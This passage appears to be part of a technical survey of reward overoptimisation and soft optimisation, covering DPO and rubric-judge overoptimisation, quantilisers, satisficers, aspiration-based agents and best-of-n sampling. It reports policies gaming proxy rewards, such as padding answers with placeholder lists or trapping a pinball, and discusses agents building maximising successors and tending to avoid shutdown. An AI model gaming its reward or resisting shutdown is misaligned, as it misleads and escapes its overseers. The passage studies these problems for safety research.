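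Overoptimisation also occurred in the experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct alignment algorithms and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the share of comparisons that the models won generally rose and then fell. Loosely constrained models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. At that point they had not seen any training example twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline.

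Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as their formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall but do not show which formula is right.

Model size mattered more here. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy and overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to overoptimisation. One likely reason is that these algorithms treat β times the log density ratio as an implicit reward, so the same network is both policy and proxy, and making it larger enlarges both.

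Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that many different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose one labeller prefers response A to response B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated response C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. This is true of a policy that gives A and B 50% each, and also of one that gives them 1% each and C 98%.

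### Judge models in 2026

In many current systems, the proxy is a language model that checks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model using a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, they scored the model's answers to separate test questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from a peak of 67.5%.

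The gap between the judges does not by itself show overoptimisation, since the stronger one may simply be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness would shift the whole curve and could not make it turn down. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes, so they also examined the answers and found that late in training these were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

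A better judge can delay the fall in true reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared two training judges on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving on HealthBench when training ended, so the experiment does not show where it would peak.

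The evidence on policy size is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters and found the same growth in exploitation as with 7 billion. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against judges that reason before giving a verdict. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded run ended at about step 460. They measured optimisation in training steps rather than KL divergence, so their result does not directly contradict that of Gao and colleagues. The largest policy also reached the highest peak, so its developer would have more to gain from training but would need to stop sooner.

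A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set does not show how well it will work in training. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered immediately, but the reasoning judges produced the lower peak in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

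### What a synthetic gold reward cannot show

These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold reward, which is itself a model's score. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold reward and what people want. One of their questions, about something full of holes, shows such a mismatch. The answer selected as the best of 30,000 described a pothole. It was worse than the sponge answer but had a higher gold reward, 0.55 against 0.48.

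If the gold model and the proxy share a mistake, a policy that exploits it raises both scores. The gold curve then peaks later than the true reward does, or does not peak at all. This is a particular concern when both models come from the same family, as in the experiments by Raychev and colleagues. In one of their settings, 94% of the stories from the policy with the highest gold score opened with the same line. The team also used a different judge to compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. This judge favoured the policies with the higher gold scores in only 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the ranking.

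A gold judge that uses the same rubric as the training judge also misses whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, even when the training judge was strong, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubric mostly rewarded completeness.

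## Quantilisation: choosing at random among the better actions

Developers need a trusted score to find the point where true reward peaks. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser is meant for developers who lack such a score but have a reference policy whose ordinary behaviour is acceptable.

### The procedure

A q-quantiliser picks at random, by the reference probabilities, from the top fraction q of actions ranked by proxy reward. The fraction refers to reference probability, so a common action takes up more of it than a rare one. The steps are as follows:

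1. Estimate the expected proxy reward of each action that the reference policy might take.
2. Sort the actions from the highest proxy reward to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, adding up reference probabilities until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
4. Drop everything else, divide the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1, and draw an action.

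Here is an invented example with q = 0.25.

| Action | Proxy reward | Reference probability | Quantiliser's probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| B | 3 | 15% | 60% | 4 |
| C | 2 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| D | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0 |

Expected proxy reward rises from 2.05 under the reference policy to 4.2 under the quantiliser. A maximiser would always choose A and get 10. But suppose A does 100 units of harm, which the proxy doesn't measure. The expected harm is 5 under the reference policy, 20 under the quantiliser and 100 under the maximiser.

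At q = 1, the quantiliser is identical to the reference policy. As q approaches 0, it concentrates on the highest-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes. It never takes an action that has zero probability under the reference policy.

### The bound on hidden costs

Write P(a) for the reference probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantiliser's. Step 4 divides by q, so Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of the action, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

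expected cost under the quantiliser = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ P(a) c(a) / q = (expected cost under the reference policy) / q.

The proof assumes nothing about the proxy, so the bound holds even for a proxy designed to favour the most harmful actions.

For example, suppose that one reference action in a million is disastrous. With q = 0.001, the chance of disaster is at most 0.000001/0.001, or one in a thousand. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 0.1% by proxy reward. If whether an action is disastrous is unrelated to its proxy reward, the chance stays at one in a million.

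The limit applies to a single decision. If a system makes a thousand independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The developer also has to know the reference policy's own disaster rate. To be 95% confident that this rate is below one in a million, the developer would have to check about 3 million reference actions and find no disasters.

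The same bound can help to set q. Suppose the proxy never understates true reward and overstates it by k on average across the reference policy's actions. The quantiliser's expected true reward is then at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. As q falls, the expected proxy reward rises, but so does k/q. If the reference policy's proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the top fraction q averages 100 − 50q. With k = 1, the guaranteed expected true reward is highest at q ≈ 0.14, where it is about 86, compared with 49 for the reference policy. At q = 0.01, it is below zero. With k = 10, the best q is about 0.45 and the guarantee is only about 55.

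A developer who knows k can calculate q, but rare disasters make k hard to estimate. An action that has a one-in-a-million probability and does 10 million units of harm adds 10 to k, and a sample of a few thousand actions would almost certainly miss it.

### Why no other policy earns more under the same cap

Suppose a developer wants a policy whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q, so each action can have a probability of at most P(a)/q. The policy that earns the most proxy reward under this cap is the q-quantiliser, which gives the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

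The cost bound also requires the cap. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, a hidden cost on that action alone would break the bound. The quantiliser therefore earns the most proxy reward of any policy that satisfies the bound for every non-negative cost.

A quantiliser keeps the highest-scoring actions even though they are the most likely to exploit the proxy. Dropping them would not improve the guarantee, because the hidden harm could equally come from the actions that remain. It would help only if the developer knew that errors were concentrated among the highest-scoring actions, and the guarantee does not depend on this assumption.

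Capping the density ratio at 1/q also limits KL divergence to ln(1/q), or 6.9 nats for q = 0.001, but a limit on KL divergence does not cap the density ratio.

### When hidden gains are possible

Taylor's bound assumes that the proxy leaves out only harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the case where the proxy may also leave out benefits. In what Carey calls a robust reward problem, true reward is the proxy reward plus an unknown implicit reward, which can be negative or positive. The agent uses human demonstrations as its reference policy. Carey assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −k across these demonstrations, because a teacher who forgets to mention a requirement will probably still respect it when demonstrating the task.

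In Carey's analysis, the policy with the best guaranteed true reward depends on the limits the developer can place on the implicit reward.

| Assumption about the implicit reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gains are at most c, losses have no limit | Quantiliser | Quantiliser's average proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Losses are at most c, gains have no limit | Maximiser or imitator, whichever guarantee is higher | Highest proxy reward − c, or demonstrators' average proxy reward − k |
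| Neither has a limit | Imitator | Demonstrators' average proxy reward − k |

The top row, where c = 0, is Taylor's case. Even modest hidden gains weaken the guarantee considerably. If k = 1 and q = 0.1, raising c from 0 to 5 increases the deduction from 10 to 55. The deduction grows because gains in most demonstrations can offset large losses in a few, so a good average is weaker evidence that the losses are small.

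When hidden losses are bounded, so is the amount a maximiser can lose, and Carey proved that no policy's guarantee exceeds the better of the maximiser's and the imitator's. When neither losses nor gains are bounded, any departure from the demonstrations is risky because it means taking some action more often and another less often. The action taken more often might carry an enormous hidden loss, and the one taken less often an enormous hidden gain. These cancel out in the demonstrations but not in the new policy.

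The last case may be the realistic one for decisions with far-reaching consequences. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of a person's ordinary decisions eventually do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. The average is zero, but a quantiliser could pick mostly from the harmful half. The assumption that the proxy leaves out only harm is more plausible for a narrow task that people already do well, where a modest improvement on their performance is enough.

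Carey also points out that many algorithms that mix imitation with optimisation have no comparable guarantee. If an algorithm adds an imitation score to a reward score and picks the action with the highest total, it puts all its probability on that action. When the range of actions is continuous, any single action has a reference probability of zero, so the density ratio is unbounded.

### Carey's experiments

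Carey tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy prone to reward hacking. For each task, a network learned to imitate only the human demonstrations in the top fraction q by proxy reward, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. Carey compared these quantilisers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

- **Mountain Car** (901 demonstrations): a car has to climb out of a valley as fast as possible, and the proxy is how far to the right it is. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go on to the finish line.
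- **Hopper** (3,835 demonstrations): a one-legged robot has to move forward, and the proxy is how far it leans forward. The maximiser leaned over and fell.
- **Video Pinball** (380 demonstrations): the proxy is the score in the game, and true reward subtracts a penalty for time that the ball spends trapped between two bumpers. The maximiser trapped the ball there, where it could bounce indefinitely.

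The quantilisers achieved higher true reward than the maximiser on all three tasks. In Hopper, only the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but this holds only for the maximiser.

Video Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, because the hidden part of its reward could only lower the total. Carey notes that practice can fall short of theory because the agent sees samples from the reference policy but not the policy itself, and because the network only approximates the top fraction. A shortage of data probably made both problems worse in Video Pinball, where the top 1% of the 380 demonstrations is about four games, compared with about 38 attempts in Hopper.

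### Repeated decisions

The bound weakens quickly if an agent quantilises each step of a long task separately. With q = 0.1, quantilising a step can make an action ten times as likely as under the reference policy. These ratios multiply, so a ten-step trajectory can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. The agent can therefore produce a sequence that the reference policy almost never would, even if each step looks ordinary.

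An agent could instead quantilise once over complete plans. Taylor compared the two approaches in a game where the agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum. The reference policy picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is one eighth. If the agent quantilises each number separately, both are always above 0.875. The reference policy produces such pairs about once in 64 tries, so they become 64 times more likely, and the average sum is about 1.88. If the agent quantilises over pairs, it picks at random among those that add up to at least 1.5. The average sum is then about 1.67, but no pair is more than 8 times more likely than under the reference policy.

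If the harm at each step depends only on that step, and the total is the sum of these harms, quantilising each step keeps the expected total to at most 1/q times the reference total. This bound can fail when harm depends on a combination of steps. In another of Taylor's examples, a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and a separate computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1. After a million minutes, that computer runs the record as a program. The trader could spell out a hostile AI without making any single trade more than twice as likely as a coin flip would. An agent that quantilised each trade on its merits would be very unlikely to write such a program, but the limit on each step does not by itself prevent it.

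*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied an agent whose observed reward is corrupt in some states, meaning that it differs from the true reward. For example, a household robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower and report the maximum. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold t, goes there and stays.

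Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most a share m of the states is corrupt. The proof also assumes that good states are common, so that at least a share 1 − t of states passes any threshold t. At worst, all the corrupt states pass and are worth nothing. The agent's average true reward is then at least

t × (1 − m/(1 − t)).

This is highest at t = 1 − √m, where it equals (1 − √m)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, and the agent loses at most about 0.06 compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same assumptions, a reward maximiser can lose almost everything, because the one state it prefers may be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues proved that this can also happen to an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward.

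They then ran agents for a million steps in a small grid of tiles, repeating each run 100 times. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1 each. The table gives average true reward for Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and for quantilisers with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All three thresholds admit only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. The last column gives the expected true reward from choosing among those tiles with equal probability.

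| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilisers, lowest to highest | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilisers did about as well as an even draw. With one, they did worse, especially at 0.8, the threshold recommended in the theorem for a grid of this size, which suggests that the implemented agent did not draw evenly in that case. The theorem's guarantee, which would have been 0.64, does not apply because most tiles in the grid were poor. Results also varied greatly between runs, as expected of an agent that picks a tile at random and stays on it.

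In most real tasks an agent cannot earn reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues extended the method to policies that collect reward from many states. High-scoring policies might all get their reward from the same corrupt state, in which case choosing among them at random would not help. The extended agent therefore requires each candidate policy to collect reward from a separate set of states, and it favours policies with larger sets. Its guarantee is weak if the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states, and Everitt and colleagues consider the agent impractical because it needs too much data and computation.

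LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists another approach from 2018, Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control. Kosoy attaches the unknown cost to states and assumes that it adds up over time. The agent then maximises

average proxy reward − η × (largest ratio of time shares),

where η is the reference policy's average hidden cost. The ratio compares the share of time that the new policy spends in a state with the share that the reference policy spends there. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 10%, the ratio is 10, however long the task lasts. The ratios therefore do not multiply from step to step. Kosoy also showed that a computer can find such a policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximisation.

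Quantilal control requires a known environment with a finite number of states, and its guarantee covers only costs that depend on the current state. To cover the trading example, the state would have to include the whole record of trades. A million binary trades have 2^1,000,000 possible records, which would be too many to do the calculation or estimate the time shares.

### Where a trusted reference policy comes from

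The guarantee is useful only if the reference policy is safe and reasonably competent. Random motor commands would make a poor reference policy for a coffee-making robot, since almost all of them make it twitch. If people steer the robot by joystick and succeed half the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.25 that uses their behaviour as its reference policy could do better than they do. If the reference is uniformly random plans, a quantiliser with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect maximiser that has only n bits to specify its plan. This gives little reassurance if a short plan can be dangerous.

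In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn observes that nobody knows how to write down a safe distribution of actions. The natural substitute is a generative model trained on human text, with a prompt asking what a good person would do to accomplish the task. But the model might produce the plan of someone who only believes they are good.

Jermyn's main objection is that making a quantiliser more powerful also makes it more dangerous. When q is near 1, the quantiliser acts like a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Lowering q makes brilliant plans more likely, but it can also make any other rare output of the model more likely, including the plans of a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. Asking the model for an extremely capable person carries a similar risk, because such a person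 might invent something beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics easier. Jermyn concludes that quantilising adds little to the underlying generative model.

A commenter replied that quantilisers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. That comparison seems fairer for a developer who would otherwise maximise the proxy, since nothing limits a maximiser's density ratio. Jermyn's comparison is the relevant one for a developer who would otherwise use the generative model unchanged.

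How much the objection matters depends on the task. Suppose the reference policy succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability p. If the proxy ranks successes at the top, q has to be about s for the quantiliser to succeed reliably, and the bound on disaster is then p/s. If s is one in a thousand and p is one in a million, the risk is at most 0.1%. If s is one in a billion and p is unchanged, the bound is above 1 and gives no protection. Quantilisation is therefore useful when the reference policy succeeds much more often than it causes disaster, which is probably not the case for a scientific breakthrough beyond human ability.

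Taylor's bound allows a single action's hidden cost to be arbitrarily large, as long as the average cost under the reference policy is small. Another commenter argued that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Carey's analysis shows that the limit must instead be on each action's hidden gains.

The commenter who defended quantilisers thought an unsafe training distribution was a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off. If a model trained on human text already produces deceptive plans at a noticeable rate, quantilisation can multiply that rate by up to 1/q.

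Quantilising also takes a lot of computing power. The simplest approximation is best-of-n, which draws 1/q samples and keeps the best, so q = 0.001 takes about a thousand samples for every decision. Jermyn suspects that the same computing power would achieve more in a larger model. Training a second model on the filtered outputs might reduce the computation needed, as the same commenter suggested, but that model would only approximate the quantiliser, as Carey's networks did. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, an advocate of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

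## Satisficing and aspiration levels, and whether mild agents stay mild

Quantilisation limits how much more likely an agent can make any action. Other forms of soft optimisation change the agent's goal, so that it no longer aims for the highest proxy reward.

### Accepting any action that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at an aspiration level instead of an optimum. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the standard procedure, in which an agent tries actions until it finds one whose value is above the aspiration level, then keeps choosing that action. The agent therefore doesn't have to compare every action. In AI safety, satisficing is instead attractive because an agent with a modest target might leave the rest of the world alone.

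Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of an agent that wants an expected total of nine paperclips. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser would keep making paperclips for as long as it could.

The definition of a satisficer sets only a minimum. Suppose one plan yields 9 paperclips, another yields 12, and a third covers a continent with factories and yields a trillion. All three meet the minimum, so the agent's choice depends on how it searches or breaks ties. If it draws actions from a reference policy and takes the first one that meets the minimum, it is a quantiliser, with q equal to the share of reference actions that do, and Taylor's bound applies. There is no such bound if a powerful planner proposes the actions.

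Capping the reward doesn't fully solve this. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a commenter distinguished two places to put the cap:

- **On the expected total, min(E[paperclips], 9).** The agent would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected total is 10.
- **On the total itself, E[min(paperclips, 9)].** The agent would reject that gamble and simply make nine paperclips. However, it is now a maximiser of a bounded reward. Raising its confidence that it has nine paperclips from 99% to 99.999% still increases its expected reward, from 8.91 to 8.9999, so it has a reason to keep counting them.

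The developer also has to choose the aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that in one model of satisficing, exploration does not settle if the level is too high. It also cites foraging studies in which animals that expect too little food tend to prefer variable sources to reliable ones. An agent whose only goal is to reach its target has a similar reason to gamble when safe actions fall short. To avoid both problems, the developer needs to know roughly what ordinary behaviour can achieve.

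### Aiming for a target value

A more recent approach also limits the agent from above. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects work from a project on agents that try to meet constraints, called aspirations, instead of maximising anything. In the simplest case, the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. More of the quantity need not be better, and it could be a temperature or a stock of apples.

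Requiring an agent to hit a target expected value does not rule out extreme behaviour either, because the agent could toss a weighted coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise the quantity. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, point out that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm looks for intermediate actions instead.

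Their example is a household robot that has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. If it reaches the market, it can buy one or two packs of three. It first calculates the lowest and highest expected number of apples that each action allows.

| Action | Chance of reaching the market | Feasible expected number of apples |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1 | 3 to 6 |
| Take public transport | 2/3 | 2 to 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

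For each action, the robot sets a target as close to 2.5 as the range allows, which gives 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying at home. It then picks one action with a target at or below 2.5 and one with a target at or above 2.5, and randomises between them so that the average is 2.5. If it picks staying at home and walking, it walks and buys one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stays at home, for an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples.

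If the robot considers public transport instead, it chooses that option with certainty, because the target of 2.5 apples is feasible. That target lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so on reaching the market the robot aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75 apples. It buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. The overall average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

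Heitzig and his co-authors prove that the expected total equals the original target if the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct, has finitely many states and contains no loops. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, using the fact that mixing and rescaling preserve averages.

The two apple plans have the same average but different risks. Walking or staying at home gives either 0 or 3 apples, while public transport can also end with 6. The algorithm leaves the choice between such plans open, and *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) suggests using this freedom for safety. The agent could prefer actions that keep it close to a default policy, as measured by KL divergence, or that keep it out of states from which it could make the world very unpredictable. The paper advises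 against fully optimising even these criteria, and would have the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely.

They also extend the method to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit while spending at most one euro per piece. The guarantee covers only the quantities that somebody thought to include, so unlike Taylor's bound, it does not limit harm that the target leaves out. The theorem would still hold if a robot met its apple target exactly by stealing the apples.

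In random simulated environments, Dima and colleagues found that the computation needed to find suitable starting policies grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. Their experiments did not test whether the agents achieve higher true reward than a maximiser when the target is a flawed proxy.

### Setting the softness from the proxy's accuracy

The developer still has to decide how high to set an aspiration level. Jeremy Gillen proposed a way to calculate the strength of optimisation in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023). In this proposal, if a proxy works well on ordinary behaviour and the developer knows how well, the developer can calculate how far the agent can safely depart from that behaviour.

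Gillen's proxy is a model that predicts a probability distribution over each policy's true reward, so its predictions include uncertainty. The developer tests it on policies drawn from a reference distribution, such as a model of human behaviour. The loss for each policy is the negative log of the probability density the model assigned to the true reward. Held-out test data provide a generalisation bound B, which the average loss on policies from the reference distribution is very unlikely to exceed.

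If the agent makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely as the reference distribution does, the argument behind Taylor's bound gives

average loss under the agent's choices + C ≤ (B + C)/q,

where C is a constant that keeps the loss from being negative. If B + C is 0.1 and q is 0.05, for example, the right-hand side is 2. Gillen then considers every true reward function that satisfies this inequality and chooses the distribution over policies that does best in the worst case. A more accurate proxy has a smaller B, which allows stronger optimisation.

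Taylor had already shown that a quantiliser is the best choice if the developer knows only the proxy's average absolute error. Unlike a quantiliser, Gillen's version sometimes also drops the highest-scoring policies, because their scores are too uncertain under the model.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the bound. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a network that classifies handwritten digits, whose true error was about 1.8%. If a developer limits the average error to k/q, a value of k that is nine times too high makes q nine times larger than necessary. Held-out data usually give a tighter bound but can miss rare disasters. Gillen illustrated the method with an artificial proxy and an invented bound, so the example shows how the calculation works but not how well it would work on a real task.

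Commenters raised several objections:

- One pointed out that almost any way of restraining an optimiser, including a KL penalty, is the best answer to some worst-case problem. The hard part is to find the worst-case problem that matches the real one. Gillen agreed, but argued that his version was the right problem and that its bound did not have to be guessed.
- Another expected developers to be tempted to allow a little more optimisation each time, until they went too far. Gillen hoped that a calculated q would be harder to tamper with than one chosen by hand, though he conceded that people would be tempted to bypass the limit.
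- A third doubted Gillen's plan for long tasks, which is to choose actions one at a time, each conditional on the earlier ones, so that the whole plan stays within the limit. The commenter suspected that exact ways of splitting up a distribution over plans are rare, so that the known weakness of quantilising step by step would return.

Gillen later worked with a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, on when soft optimisation is needed. Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023), in *AISC team report*, conclude that an agent with correct beliefs about the proxy's errors should maximise expected true reward, since it would already discount suspiciously high scores. Soft optimisation makes sense only if those beliefs are wrong, and they probably are, because strong optimisation leads to actions on which designers have little data. In the team's simulation, where some actions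 had unreliable scores and the agent did not correctly identify which, expected true reward fell at the highest scores.

The team left tests of soft optimisers for future work. One member, Benjamin Kolb, later proposed such tests in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project plan for the 2025 camp. Kolb planned to approximate quantilisation in reinforcement learning by smoothly capping the total reward, then to compare it with standard methods in games that contain deliberate reward hacks. One difficulty is that an agent that imitates only the attempts that ended above the threshold may copy gambles that succeeded by luck. The plan contains no results, so Carey's three simulated tasks remain more informative about true reward than any of the tests described here.

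### Successors and subagents

A mild agent that works as intended may still build an agent that is not mild. *E(U(there exists an agent A maximising U)*, a post that restates Armstrong's argument, argues that adding a maximiser with the same goal raises expected reward, because a maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected reward and a satisficer sometimes does not. A satisficer that needs to reach a threshold can therefore do so by building a maximiser or by turning itself into one.

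This argument assumes that the agent can build or modify AI systems and that it judges the result only by the proxy. It shows that a satisficer may accept a maximiser as its successor, but not that it must. A satisficer that can easily reach its target by ordinary means has no need to build a maximiser.

*Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about quantilisers. An agent design "tiles" if its agents have reason to make their successors work the same way. Demski and Garrabrant write that quantilisation does not seem likely to tile, because a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its own algorithm when it improves itself or builds a new agent. Tiling proofs for some satisficers show that a satisficer can trust a successor that also aims for a threshold, but not that it would reject a maximiser as its successor.

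Taylor's bound provides a partial answer for quantilisers, because it limits how often they build a maximiser, just as it limits any other action. The protection is weaker if the reference policy is a model of software engineers, whose ordinary work includes writing programs that optimise things. In the discussion of Gillen's proposal, a commenter said that quantilisers can be made to preserve their design and mentioned forthcoming work by Alex Appel. Gillen's best guess was to penalise policies that gain much more power than a quantiliser would be expected to.

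An aspiration-based agent with a target number of apples has some protection against building a maximising successor, because a successor that maximised apples would overshoot the target. But it could still build a successor that goes to extremes to hit the target exactly. Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Informal introduction*, suggest a further rule against causing other agents to maximise, but leave it outside the scope of their project.

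The problem can also arise inside an agent. An agent that builds houses might delegate the stairs to a subsystem whose only goal is to build good stairs. Limits on the main agent's choices would not restrain that subsystem. Demski and Garrabrant add that such a subsystem can arise unintentionally. A search through a rich enough set of programs can find one that is itself an optimiser, with a goal that matched the intended one only in the cases the search checked.

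### Power-seeking without maximisation

Alexander Turner's objection applies even if a mild agent never builds another agent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends earlier theorems about optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions. These are all retargetable, meaning that changing the reward function can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, presents retargetability as sufficient for a tendency to seek power.

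Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose between two others. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser accepts shutdown in the two cases where shutdown is worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. Shutdown is one of these in four cases, and the satisficer then picks it half the time, so averaged over the six cases it also accepts shutdown one third of the time. If 99 outcomes required the agent to keep running, both agents would accept shutdown only 1% of the time on average.

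The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, where the larger contains n copies of the smaller. Among all the ways to rearrange a reward function's values, those that make the agent favour the larger set outnumber those that make it favour the smaller by at least n to one. More power usually means more reachable outcomes, so this tendency grows with the power at stake. The theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected rewards of the available options, so it also applies to agents that aim for a target, such as one that accepts only plans with an expected reward of exactly 1.

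The result applies only if the agent can reach the outcomes it selects. An agent that presses random buttons in Pac-Man soon loses, whereas one that picks a random final state and knows how to get there will usually have to survive the first level. The theorem also counts rearrangements of a reward function, and developers do not choose among these at random. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems do not establish a tendency strong enough to support the case for existential risk from AI. However, a developer who cannot foresee the consequences of a reward function cannot be confident that it is one of the exceptions.

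For quantilisers, the theorem requires a reference policy that gives all plans equal probability. Taylor proposed using a trusted reference policy instead, which changes the result. In the example with three outcomes, suppose the reference policy accepts shutdown 90% of the time and chooses each of the others 5% of the time. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 then keeps running at most 20% of the time, whichever outcome has the highest reward, and 10% of the time on average. With a uniform reference policy, the average would be 67%. Aspiration-based agents can get similar protection by preferring actions close to a default policy, because their choices then depend on more than expected reward.

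## Best-of-n sampling and softer selection

Best-of-n approximates a quantiliser with q = 1/n. Developers can apply it to any language model they can sample from, and can adjust the optimisation strength for each prompt by drawing more or fewer samples.

### What n limits

Rank every possible output by proxy reward and give it a percentile u between 0 and 1. Under the reference policy, all percentiles are equally likely. The best of n samples falls below u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ. Its probability density at u is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹. The reference policy has a density of 1 everywhere, so this is also the density ratio. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm under best-of-n. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n samples,

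KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The density ratio is largest at the top of the ranking, where it equals n. The same limit follows more simply from the fact that best-of-n can return an output only if it has drawn it at least once, which has probability at most n times the output's reference probability. The quantiliser's cost bound therefore applies with n in place of 1/q, so if hidden costs are never negative, their expected value is at most n times what it is under the reference policy.

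The table compares best-of-n with the quantiliser that has the same cap on the density ratio. The last two columns give the average percentile of the chosen output.

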